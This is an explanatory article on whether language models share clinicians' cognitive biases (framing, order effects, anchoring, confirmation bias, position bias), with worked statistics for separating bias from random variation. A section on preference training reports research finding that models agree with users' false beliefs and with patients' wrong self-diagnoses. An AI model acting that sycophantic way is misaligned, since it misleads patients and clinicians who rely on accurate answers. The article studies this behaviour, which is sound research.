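# Whether language models share clinicians' cognitive biases

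## Cognitive biases in clinicians, and how a language model reads a case

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. Psychologists have described dozens in ordinary people. Medical researchers took up the idea because doctors often have to settle on a diagnosis from a history, an examination and a few test results, which seldom prove it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text how a piece of writing is likely to continue. People now use them to suggest diagnoses, decide how urgently a patient needs care and recommend treatment. Experiments on whether the models share clinicians' biases mostly borrow their designs from earlier experiments on doctors.

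An error is systematic when it leans in one direction. A doctor who overestimates the risk of a blood clot on Monday and underestimates it on Tuesday is inconsistent, but not biased in this sense. Calling a judgement biased also requires a standard for what it should have been. The simplest standard is the truth about the patient, when it is known, and another is the rules of probability. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1995), in *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, gave family physicians a written case and compared their estimates with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from the probability of a disease before testing and revises it according to each test's accuracy. The physicians erred mainly in the starting probability, not in how they rated the tests or revised their estimates.

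A third standard is invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Researchers can detect a violation without knowing the right answer, because they only need to see that the same facts drew two different responses. They usually test invariance with vignettes, short written patient cases that they can alter one feature at a time. If changing only the wording or order of a case changes the answers, the result is a presentation effect.

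"Bias" can also mean that a doctor or a model judges patients differently because of their race, sex or income. A cognitive bias can distort judgement about any patient, and a clinician could show one while treating every demographic group alike.

### Wording

A framing effect is a presentation effect that comes from wording. Suppose a surgeon tells some patients that nine in ten people survive an operation, and tells others that one in ten die of it. If the first group consents more often, the wording has affected patients' decisions.

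McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, ran the best-known medical experiment of this kind. They asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many people out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died:

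| | Surgery: alive / dead | Radiation: alive / dead |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| After one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| After five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

The survival and mortality versions give the same information, since each percentage is 100 minus its counterpart. Yet Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of respondents preferred radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version, and that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. *Puzzle*, a teaching page on the website statistics.com, says that 84% of the physicians chose surgery in the survival version and 50% in the mortality version. These figures are second-hand and describe a simplified version of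 the experiment, but the physicians' split matters because researchers later compared it with answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

The physicians imagined themselves as patients, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what they would have advised someone else. Respondents also chose surgery more often when the questionnaire named the two treatments. But the names gave them information, so only the switch from describing the chances of living to describing the chances of dying looks like a pure change of wording.

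Even that switch may partly reflect a misreading of the numbers. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a far larger gap: 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version, with a clear effect among the medical students too. But most of those who read the death figures thought the arithmetic was wrong. Some had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients, although the 32 already include the 10. Macchi and Zulato then gave half of a new sample of 180 students the wording "22 more" and "34 more", and the framing effect disappeared. In the other half, who read the original wording, the gap was still 64.4% to 22.2%.

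On this account, the respondents had taken different facts from the two texts, so their differing answers were not inconsistent. The evidence comes from students, and earlier researchers who gave the deaths for each interval had disagreed about whether the effect persists. Still, anyone who tests for framing, in people or in software, has to make sure that both versions are equally easy to understand, or the comparison may measure comprehension instead.

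Clinicians also use the word "framing" more loosely. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a scan request that reads "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease", after which the radiologist attributes a bowel mass to Crohn's and discounts cancer. "Probable Crohn's disease" is a colleague's opinion, and removing it would change the information as well as the wording. The example therefore shows the influence of a suggestion, which needs a separate test.

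### Order, and two meanings of recency

An order effect occurs when the order of information changes a judgment, as wording does in framing. For example, a woman arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and her doctor learns either at the start or at the end that she has just taken a long flight, which raises the risk of a clot. The doctor shows an order effect if the estimate of that risk depends on when the flight came up. The effect is called primacy when early information gets extra weight, and recency when late information does.

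Probability theory has no place for either. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease after the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio expresses how much more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

A product does not depend on the order of its factors. When findings overlap, each ratio must account for the earlier findings, but the product is still the same in any order.

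Physicians can reach different estimates from the same evidence depending on the order in which they read it. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 400 family physicians a vignette about a young woman with painful urination and got 315 usable replies. The history and examination pointed towards a urinary infection, and the laboratory results pointed away from it. One group read the history and examination first, and the other read them last. After the opening complaint, the two groups' average estimates of the probability of infection were 67.4% and 67.8%. By the end, the average had fallen to 50.9% among physicians who read the history and examination first and 59.1% among those who read them last. Converted to odds, these averages imply that the first group treated the evidence as halving the odds of infection, and the second as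 cutting them by about a third.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, also found recency. Their patient had a history of lung cancer, a new and passing neurological disturbance, and a normal head scan. Family physicians estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history came last. The effect appeared regardless of the physicians' experience, and whether they gave one estimate at the end or revised it after every item. The psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn's standard model of how people update beliefs had wrongly predicted primacy for the single final estimate. A researcher who looks only for lasting first impressions could therefore miss an order effect in the opposite direction.

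Doctors also speak of recency across cases, when a patient they saw last week affects how they judge the patient in front of them. Psychologists usually attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, looked for it in the records of 104 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which covered 7,370 emergency physicians and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath. On average, physicians tested 9.0% of these patients for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), or about 15% of the usual rate. Ly found no statistically significant rise over the next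 50 days, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude one.

Good checks make a general burst of caution an unlikely explanation for this result. A diagnosis of collapsed lung did not change the rate of embolism testing, a diagnosis of embolism did not change the rate of thyroid tests or hand X-rays, and the patients looked similar before and after. But the design has no standard for the right amount of testing, so Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were excessive or made up for too few before. Calling the effect a bias also assumes that one patient's clot is not evidence about whether the next patient has one. That assumption is reasonable for clots but would be wrong for influenza, where a case yesterday is evidence of what is going round.

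### First impressions and the search for evidence

Anchoring is adjusting too little from an initial piece of information or a first judgement. For example, a triage nurse writes "panic attack" beside a breathless woman's name. Her blood oxygen then comes back low, and the doctor becomes only slightly less sure of panic when the doctor should reconsider the diagnosis from scratch.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, found a natural version of this in the same hospital system. They took 108,019 emergency visits by patients who had heart failure and came in short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the reason that the triage nurse had entered before the physician arrived mentioned heart failure. In the others it did not, although these patients had the diagnosis too. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the figures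 were:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Physicians found an embolism during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism came to light within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row provides the kind of standard that the study of recent patients lacked. Patients in the two groups were apparently about equally likely to have a clot, but when the note mentioned heart failure, physicians caught fewer of the clots on the day of the visit. The evidence is still observational. Mentions of heart failure were not assigned at random, and the patients whose notes included them tended to have more severe heart failure. Ly and colleagues also accept that some patients may have described their symptoms to both the nurse and the physician as a flare-up of heart failure,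 in which case the patient's account, not the note, anchored the physician. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference, from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 points higher, is compatible with a modest real difference in risk.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in ways that support a diagnosis the clinician already favours. For example, a doctor who suspects a panic attack may ask a breathless woman about stress at work but not about her swollen calf.

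Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, designed a case to expose this kind of search. They gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a vignette about a 65-year-old man who had come to hospital after an apparent overdose of sleeping pills and said he was often close to tears. Participants had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. The correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's, but the vignette pointed to depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression as their preliminary diagnosis. Participants then saw twelve one-line summaries of further information, six supporting each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text behind as many as they liked. Taken together, the full texts strongly favoured Alzheimer's.

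A search counted as confirmatory if it included more evidence items for the preliminary diagnosis than against it. 13% of the psychiatrists and 25% of the students searched this way. Of the psychiatrists who did, 70% reached the wrong diagnosis, compared with 47% of those whose search was balanced and 27% of those who mostly sought contrary evidence.

This experiment is weaker evidence of confirmation bias in psychiatrists than the proof it is often cited as. On average, the psychiatrists asked for more items against the first diagnosis (4.6) than for it (3.8). The confirmatory group had ten members, so its 70% is seven people. They chose how to search, and someone already convinced of depression might both search narrowly and stick with that diagnosis. Looking for contrary evidence also had an advantage here because the first diagnosis was wrong by design. Mendel and colleagues point out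 that the same habit could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Anchoring and confirmation bias often produce the same result, a first impression that persists despite the evidence against it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) separates them by mechanism. Anchoring gives too much weight to a starting point, which need not have any medical meaning. One of the paper's suggested neutral anchors is a remark that this is the 47th patient of the day. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, which the subject then favors when asking questions or interpreting the answers. A triage note that names a disease could set off either bias, and a researcher cannot tell which from the final diagnosis alone. Much depends on whether the experimenter presents the whole case at once, reveals it in stages, or lets the subject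 ask for information, since only the last format records what the subject looks for.

Experiments do not always produce these effects, either. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers tried to bias internal medicine residents towards particular wrong diagnoses, including tuberculosis and hypoglycaemia. The attempt failed overall, although in several cases the residents gave the planted diagnosis more often, but not significantly. Resisting a planted diagnosis therefore does not show that a model has done better than doctors unless doctors have been misled by the same one.

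### How a case reaches a language model

A language model receives the instructions, the patient's case and the question as one sequence of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the end. This process repeats with the longer sequence until the answer is complete.

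Suppose that after the words "the most likely diagnosis is", a model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 60%, heart failure 25% and everything else 15%. If asked the same question 100 times, it would answer pulmonary embolism about 60 times, so a single answer may not be the one it gives most often. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, and at the lowest setting the software always takes the most probable token.

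The survival and mortality versions of a treatment choice are different sequences of text, as are two orderings of the same patient history. The model computes its probabilities separately for each version. These may agree or differ depending on what the model learned in training, so both versions have to be run to find out. The names of human biases are used here to describe patterns in answers, without implying a cause. For instance, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) likens a model's invention of details missing from a patient's notes to a physician's confirmation bias, but attributes the two to different origins.

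The format of a vignette matters for a model as it does for a doctor. A model that receives the whole case at once has every fact in its input before it starts to answer. If it receives the case in stages and answers at each one, the input for each new diagnosis also includes its earlier answers.

Unlike a physician, who cannot choose to forget last week's embolism, a model that starts a fresh session retains nothing from earlier patients, because answering a question does not ordinarily change the stored numbers set in training. An earlier case can affect today's answer only if something supplies it to the model, such as a user continuing the same conversation, a memory feature inserting notes from previous sessions, or a researcher including the case deliberately. Training also affects the model's answers, since some diseases appear in the training text far more often than others, but this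 effect does not depend on which patient came before.

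## The argument that models should be free of these biases

A model that retains nothing from last week's patients cannot overreact to one of them. People extend this reasoning to other human weaknesses. Doctors get tired and hurry when the waiting room is full. They also dislike some patients and may label them "complainers", an example of emotion distorting judgement from The Week's *Health care is full of cognitive biases. Some think AI can help*. Software does not get tired, rushed or annoyed. Greengrass (2025), in *Transforming Clinical Reasoning*, expects AI to perform consistently, "unaffected by fatigue or information overload", and potentially to reduce cognitive bias.

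In its strongest form, the argument promises more than a reduction:

1. Clinicians' biases come from fatigue, time pressure, emotion and memorable recent patients.
2. A language model has none of these.
3. Therefore a language model does not have the biases.

### Testing the premises

Fatigue and hurry explain little of what experimenters have found in doctors. Bergus and colleagues sent their vignette to family physicians, who could presumably answer when it suited them, and the order of the evidence still changed the physicians' estimates. Tversky and Kahneman explained the lung cancer results by proposing that cutting a small risk of death to zero feels like a large gain. That explanation would apply to a well-rested doctor too.

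Memorable patients mislead some doctors more than others. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an experiment on 62 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands. They saw some initial cases and then diagnosed eight new patients, four of whom resembled the initial cases but had different diseases. Residents who knew more about the findings that separate the look-alike diseases were misled by the resemblance in an average of 0.35 of the four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so something correlated with it may explain the difference. Still, gaps in knowledge seem to matter as well as recent patients, and a model can have such gaps too.

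It is nearly true that a model has none of the listed causes. It performs the same kind of calculation for the hundredth patient as for the first, and nothing in it wears down over a shift. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested what follows from that. They gave ChatGPT the vignettes from five earlier experiments, in which 265 residents had become less accurate when the researchers added something misleading. In two of the experiments it came before the patients: participants first assessed a proposed diagnosis or a Wikipedia page about a disease, and then diagnosed people who seemed to have that disease but did not. In the other three it was part of the patient's own story. The percentages of correct diagnoses, without and with the misleading material, were:

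| Misleading material | Residents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike case beforehand | 55 → 39 | 75 → 75 |
| Wikipedia page beforehand | 70 → 56 | 50 → 50 |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64 → 54 | 67 → 50 |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51 → 41 | 63 → 50 |
| Distracting findings at the start | 54 → 39 | 58 → 25 |
| Distracting findings at the end | 54 → 44 | 58 → 34 |

The top two rows are the best evidence for the argument. The look-alike case was in the same prompt as the new patients, yet it had no effect on GPT-4's accuracy, even when the researchers added an instruction to keep it in mind. The researchers ran the vignettes 50 times, but these rows still rest on only twelve patients.

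The results for disruptive patients count against this argument. GPT-4's accuracy fell when a vignette described aggression or distrust, which could happen without the model disliking anyone. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the model treated the behaviour as a symptom. The results for distracting findings are weaker evidence of bias. One vignette mentioned smoking, long use of anti-inflammatory painkillers and a father with a stomach ulcer. These do make an ulcer more likely, although this patient had stomach cancer.

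Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a third premise, that fatigue, time pressure, emotion and recent patients are the only things that can produce these biases, in software as well as in people. At least three other things might produce them in a language model: the text it learned from, the way it processes position in a sequence, and training that rewards agreement.

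### Patterns learned from human text

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and it reflects their habits of judgement. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the Toronto researchers Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier started from this hypothesis when they tested GPT-4. If writers recommend an operation more often after mentioning its survival rate than after mentioning its death rate, a model that has learned how such passages continue would show a framing effect without anything like a fear of death. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, give much the same account of framing.

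A similar account exists for availability bias. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a model that diagnoses cancer in a young woman with a mobile breast lump because cancer is so prominent in its training text, although a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment in which four commercial models recommended outdated formulas that adjust kidney and lung function for race, apparently because older texts repeat them so often.

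Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of instructions with good answers (fine-tuning). In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage shapes the biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instructions and on the other's, and repeated every combination three times. They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to the same question plus a trigger. For anchoring, the trigger was a preliminary question about whether "you" intend to allocate more than 74% to some purpose.

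Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. On a scale where 1 means groups are perfectly distinct and 0 means they overlap, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028 and at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

This is decent evidence that much of the pattern is in place before fine-tuning, but it does not show that the text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. A score of 0.104 still means a lot of overlap, and the benchmark is general, not clinical. Fine-tuning also mattered. Both pretrained models scored close to zero on one test of belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026)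 summarises earlier studies with similarly mixed results. Some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while instruction tuning gave other models new biases. So models do not simply inherit doctors' biases. GPT-4, for example, handled base rates almost perfectly in Wang and Redelmeier's test, where doctors often fail.

### Position in the sequence

A language model has many layers, each of which updates the model's internal representation of every word by mixing in information from other words, a step called attention. Most chatbots use causal masking, which lets each word draw only on itself and the words before it. This rule alone can bias a model towards early words.

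If each word in a three-word input draws equally on itself and the words before it, as roughly happens in an untrained network, then after one layer the third word's representation is one third each of the first, second and third words. The next layer averages the three words' representations again. By then the first word makes up all of its own representation, half of the second word's and a third of the third word's, so its share of the third word's new representation is (1 + ½ + ⅓) ÷ 3, or 61%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with attention alone this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

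Real networks also have residual connections, which carry a word's representation around the attention step unchanged. If half of the representation takes this bypass in each layer, the last word recovers and the middle word comes off worst:

| Shares in the third word after two layers | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half bypasses attention | 32% | 24% | 44% |

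In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived this U-shape mathematically and found it in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks, and it remained in Qwen2 after training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that causal masking shifts weight towards early words as layers accumulate, and that stronger residual connections shift it towards recent ones.

Experiments show the effect in behaviour as well. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up an answer that was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, so the training data did not favour any position. They tested the networks on pairs of sequences that differed only in which position was correct. The networks tended to do better when the answer came early, and adding layers strengthened this bias.

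Which parts of a list a model favours also depends on what it has to retrieve during training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Some models had to repeat the whole list in any order. They learned to do this almost perfectly, but tended to start from the beginning, as people do. Other models had to repeat only the last one to seven words, and recalled the words nearest the end best. When GPT-2 had to learn both tasks together, it recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but now started from either end.

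Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to two other model designs to test whether primacy depends on processing words in one direction. A recurrent network, which reads word by word, showed strong primacy. T5, which processes its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start recall anywhere in the list. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of causal masking. The researchers also disrupted the layers in which the first token attracts most attention regardless of its meaning. Recall of the whole list got worse, most of all for the first item, while recall of the last few words hardly changed.

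They attribute recency to the demands of training, but Chowdhury's untrained networks already favoured the last word. Training may therefore strengthen a tendency that comes at least partly from residual connections. These experiments are mostly about finding items in a sequence, whereas a doctor's order effect is about how much weight a finding gets. A model could retrieve every fact in a short vignette and still weigh the facts differently if their order changed. GPT-4 did favour the opening symptom in one of Wang and Redelmeier's cases, but the architecture alone does not determine which end of a patient's history will count for more.

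### Training that rewards agreement

After fine-tuning, many developers train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. If raters like being agreed with, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly.

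Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, their result reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Here β is how strongly training favors higher-reward responses. Suppose that a model agrees with a wrong suggestion 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the exponential term equals 3. The odds become 3 to 4, so the model agrees 43% of the time. If correcting the suggestion earns the higher reward, the same training reduces agreement. A model that almost never agreed before training would barely change.

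Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, though correcting replies scored higher for most. The questions covered general knowledge, not medicine.

Human raters may not be the main source of models' tendency to agree with users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences and found only a weak preference for agreement, often where the user was right. They also had an AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning agreement. For social harmony, it wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious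 corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model to satisfy 20 such sets of instructions, which they had picked because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions favouring the opposite values. The difference is small, but it has nothing to do with fatigue or emotion. In medicine, the corresponding behaviour is deference to the user. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, all six models tested leaned towards simulated patients' wrong self-diagnoses.

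### How past cases come back

An application can also undo the advantage of a fresh session. Some assistants save a profile of the user and add it before each new question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with synthetic users, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. A long earlier conversation raised agreement by about 2 points even when it came from a different user, but a long series of unrelated science and coding questions slightly lowered it.

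Earlier patients' cases can enter the prompt in the same way as facts about users. A hospital's software might search its records for cases similar to the new patient's and add them to the prompt. Experimenters also choose cases by resemblance when they try to mislead residents. A developer might also include a few solved cases to show the model how to answer, and Wu and colleagues cite studies in which changing the order of such examples made models perform significantly worse. However, look-alike cases did not sway GPT-4's diagnoses, which shows that including an earlier patient in the prompt does not necessarily change the diagnosis.

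### Strengths that could counter bias

Mahajan and colleagues also see ways models could reduce bias. A model can review its own answer when asked. In one study they cite, GPT-4 made fewer anchoring errors when a series of prompts had it debate and revise its diagnosis. In another, a model diagnosing radiology cases did better when it had to summarise the findings before proposing a diagnosis.

A model can also read a whole note, the patient's history and the relevant guidelines together, which may help it detect when an early hunch has dominated everything written since. GPT-4 has accurately flagged stigmatising language in emergency and discharge notes, and the results showed that staff used it disproportionately about Black, transgender and unstably housed patients. A model can write out its reasoning for a clinician or another program to check. Mahajan and colleagues accept that this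 explanation may be a plausible story composed after the fact, but contradictions and omissions in it can still signal a wrong answer.

These are good reasons to use models against bias, but if a second look reduces a model's anchoring errors, the model was making such errors on the first. It is also not obvious that designers should remove every such tendency. Mahajan and colleagues propose that suggestibility may be part of what makes a model responsive, and a model that never deferred to its user would also ignore a doctor who was right.

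The argument does show that some human causes of bias are absent in models. A model does not misjudge a patient because it is tired after a long shift, and in a fresh session its answer cannot be the result of an embolism case from last week. Researchers still have to measure whether the answer changes with the wording of a case or the order of its details. The model's lack of memory makes this easier, because they can give it both versions of a case as many times as necessary without the first affecting its answer to the second, whereas a doctor might remember the first.

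## The difference between no bias, consistent bias and random variation

If a researcher gives a model two versions of the same case 100 times each and the two sets of answers match, a large framing effect is unlikely, but all the answers could still be wrong. If the researcher asks only once per version and the answers differ, the cause may be chance. Telling these situations apart requires separate measurements of accuracy, the difference between versions, and the variation among repeated answers to the same version.

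### Shift, distance and spread

Call the versions A and B, and suppose the model must recommend either surgery or radiation. The shift is the effect of changing the version:

shift = P(surgery given A) − P(surgery given B)

P(surgery given A) is the probability that the model recommends surgery when it reads version A. Researchers estimate it from repeated runs. A presentation effect is a nonzero shift.

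The distance is how far the average answer lies from a reference, the share of answers that should recommend surgery according to some outside standard:

distance = [P(surgery given A) + P(surgery given B)] ÷ 2 − reference

The spread is how much the answers vary when the input stays exactly the same. A common measure is Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

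H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that give recommendation k, and the sum covers every recommendation the model gave. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same. With two options, it peaks at 1 bit when the answers split evenly. If a model recommends surgery 30% of the time, H = 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits.

Now suppose that the reference is 30%, and compare three imaginary models:

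| | Surgery in A | Surgery in B | Shift | Distance | Entropy in A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.88 / 0.88 bits |
| Always-surgery model | 100% | 100% | 0 | +70 points | 0 / 0 bits |
| Wording-sensitive model | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 0 | 1.00 / 0.47 bits |

The always-surgery model would pass a test for framing alone, as would the matching model. A check of the average alone would pass the wording-sensitive model, because it recommends surgery 20 points too often in version A and 20 points too rarely in version B. Reporting the distance for each version as well as for the average is therefore safer.

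A model's answers can be poor even when misleading information doesn't shift them. In Schmidt and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, GPT-4 got only half of the diagnoses right with or without the misleading page.

### Telling a shift from chance

The matching model has no framing effect, but if a researcher prompts it once with each version, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The wording-sensitive model's answers will differ 50% of the time, so one answer per version hardly distinguishes a model with a 40-point shift from one with none.

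Running each version enough times solves this. With ten runs per version, the standard error of the matching model's shift is about 20 points, so chance alone will often produce a gap of that size. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 6.5 points. Even then, failing to detect a shift does not show that there is none. Showing that requires a different statistical test.

In their editorial *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, Rodman and Zwaan (2026) object that sensitivity and specificity, the usual scores for diagnostic tests, ignore this variation because they assume a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

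In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study outside medicine, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question. They added cues that should not matter, such as a claim that most people preferred one of the answers, and counted how often a cue changed a model's choice. To correct for chance, they also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted how often the choice changed between the two runs. They called the remainder the excess.

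Eight of the models tested were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Six of the eight made the same choice on more than 99.7% of repeated prompts in one of the two question sets. Yet each of the eight was biased in at least three of twelve tests, where bias meant an excess clearly above 5 in 100. All eight changed some choices when the two answers swapped places.

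The correction for chance also changed which kind of model looked better. Without it, the median decision model seemed more robust than the median 2026 chatbot-style model in eight of eleven tests, but with it in only three. The chatbot-style models changed their choices more often when a question was repeated unchanged, so some of the changes first counted as effects of the cues were random. Random variation can also hide a bias. Solar Decide, a decision model, had the fewest confirmed biases, but it changed about one in ten choices on repetition in the same question set, and seven of its twelve results were too uncertain to classify.

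The excess works well for models that rarely contradict themselves, which was true of most models tested here. Lukassen and colleagues accept that it can slightly understate the bias of an inconsistent model, but in the worked example it can miss the bias entirely. If version A is the original, the excess is zero despite the 40-point shift, because two answers from the wording-sensitive model to A agree half the time, and so do an answer to A and an answer to B (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). If B is the original, the excess is 32 points, because repeated answers to B agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% between versions. For noisy models, it is better to run both versions many times and compare the percentages directly.

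Entropy offers another way to separate the two kinds of variation. If a researcher pools the answers to both versions, the total entropy splits into two parts:

total entropy = entropy due to the version + average entropy within a version

When responses to the different wordings are pooled, the matching model and the wording-sensitive model both recommend surgery 30% of the time, so both have a total entropy of 0.88 bits. All of the matching model's entropy is random variation, while the wording-sensitive model's consists of 0.73 bits of random variation and 0.15 bits from the wording.

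*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) applied this split to 20 questions, such as whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. The study put each question to the models 20 times neutrally and 20 times with each of two cues, for instance that the user hoped the answer was yes or that the user hoped it was no. All 16 commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave 60 compatible answers on at least 17 of the questions. Where answers varied appreciably, mostly in versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow and often harmful material, random variation was several times larger than variation due to the cue. But most of the questions had well-known answers, so the wording had little room to change them. A question about a patient for whom either of two treatments is reasonable would be a harder test.

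### Consistent bias and reliable presentation effects

Suppose a model always recommends surgery when it reads version A and never when it reads version B. Its answers are fully predictable within each version, so its entropy is zero, but its recommendation rate shifts by 100 percentage points between versions. This presentation effect is consistent, and comparing the two versions will reveal it.

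A consistent bias is an error in the same direction in both versions, so comparing them cannot reveal it. A possible example comes from work cited by Mahajan and colleagues, in which four commercial models recommended outdated kidney and lung formulas. If a model recommends such a formula however the user words the question, its answers are invariant but still wrong. Finding the error requires checking the answers against an outside standard, in this case the current formula.

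The pattern of errors across many cases can give a first indication. *FramingQA* (2026), which tests how question wording affects models, includes a strict accuracy score that credits a case only if the model answers every version correctly. Suppose each case has four versions and the model is right 80% of the time on each. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴). If it always failed on the same fifth of the cases, it would get all four right in 80%. A strict score well above 41% would therefore mean that the model tends to fail on the same cases, whichever version it reads.

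That still does not establish a bias, since difficult cases may produce scattered wrong answers. The researcher also has to look at which wrong answers the model gives. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, between 46.7% and 81.0% of the six models' errors matched the simulated patient's wrong self-diagnosis. Errors spread evenly over three wrong options would have matched it a third of the time. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others even without the patient's remark, so this comparison is not conclusive by itself. But accuracy also fell when the patient stated the belief, by 39 points in the most affected model, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo.

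Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a related division borrowed from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

For multiple-choice questions, bias in this sense is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. They then calculate what fraction of a model's error comes from variance.

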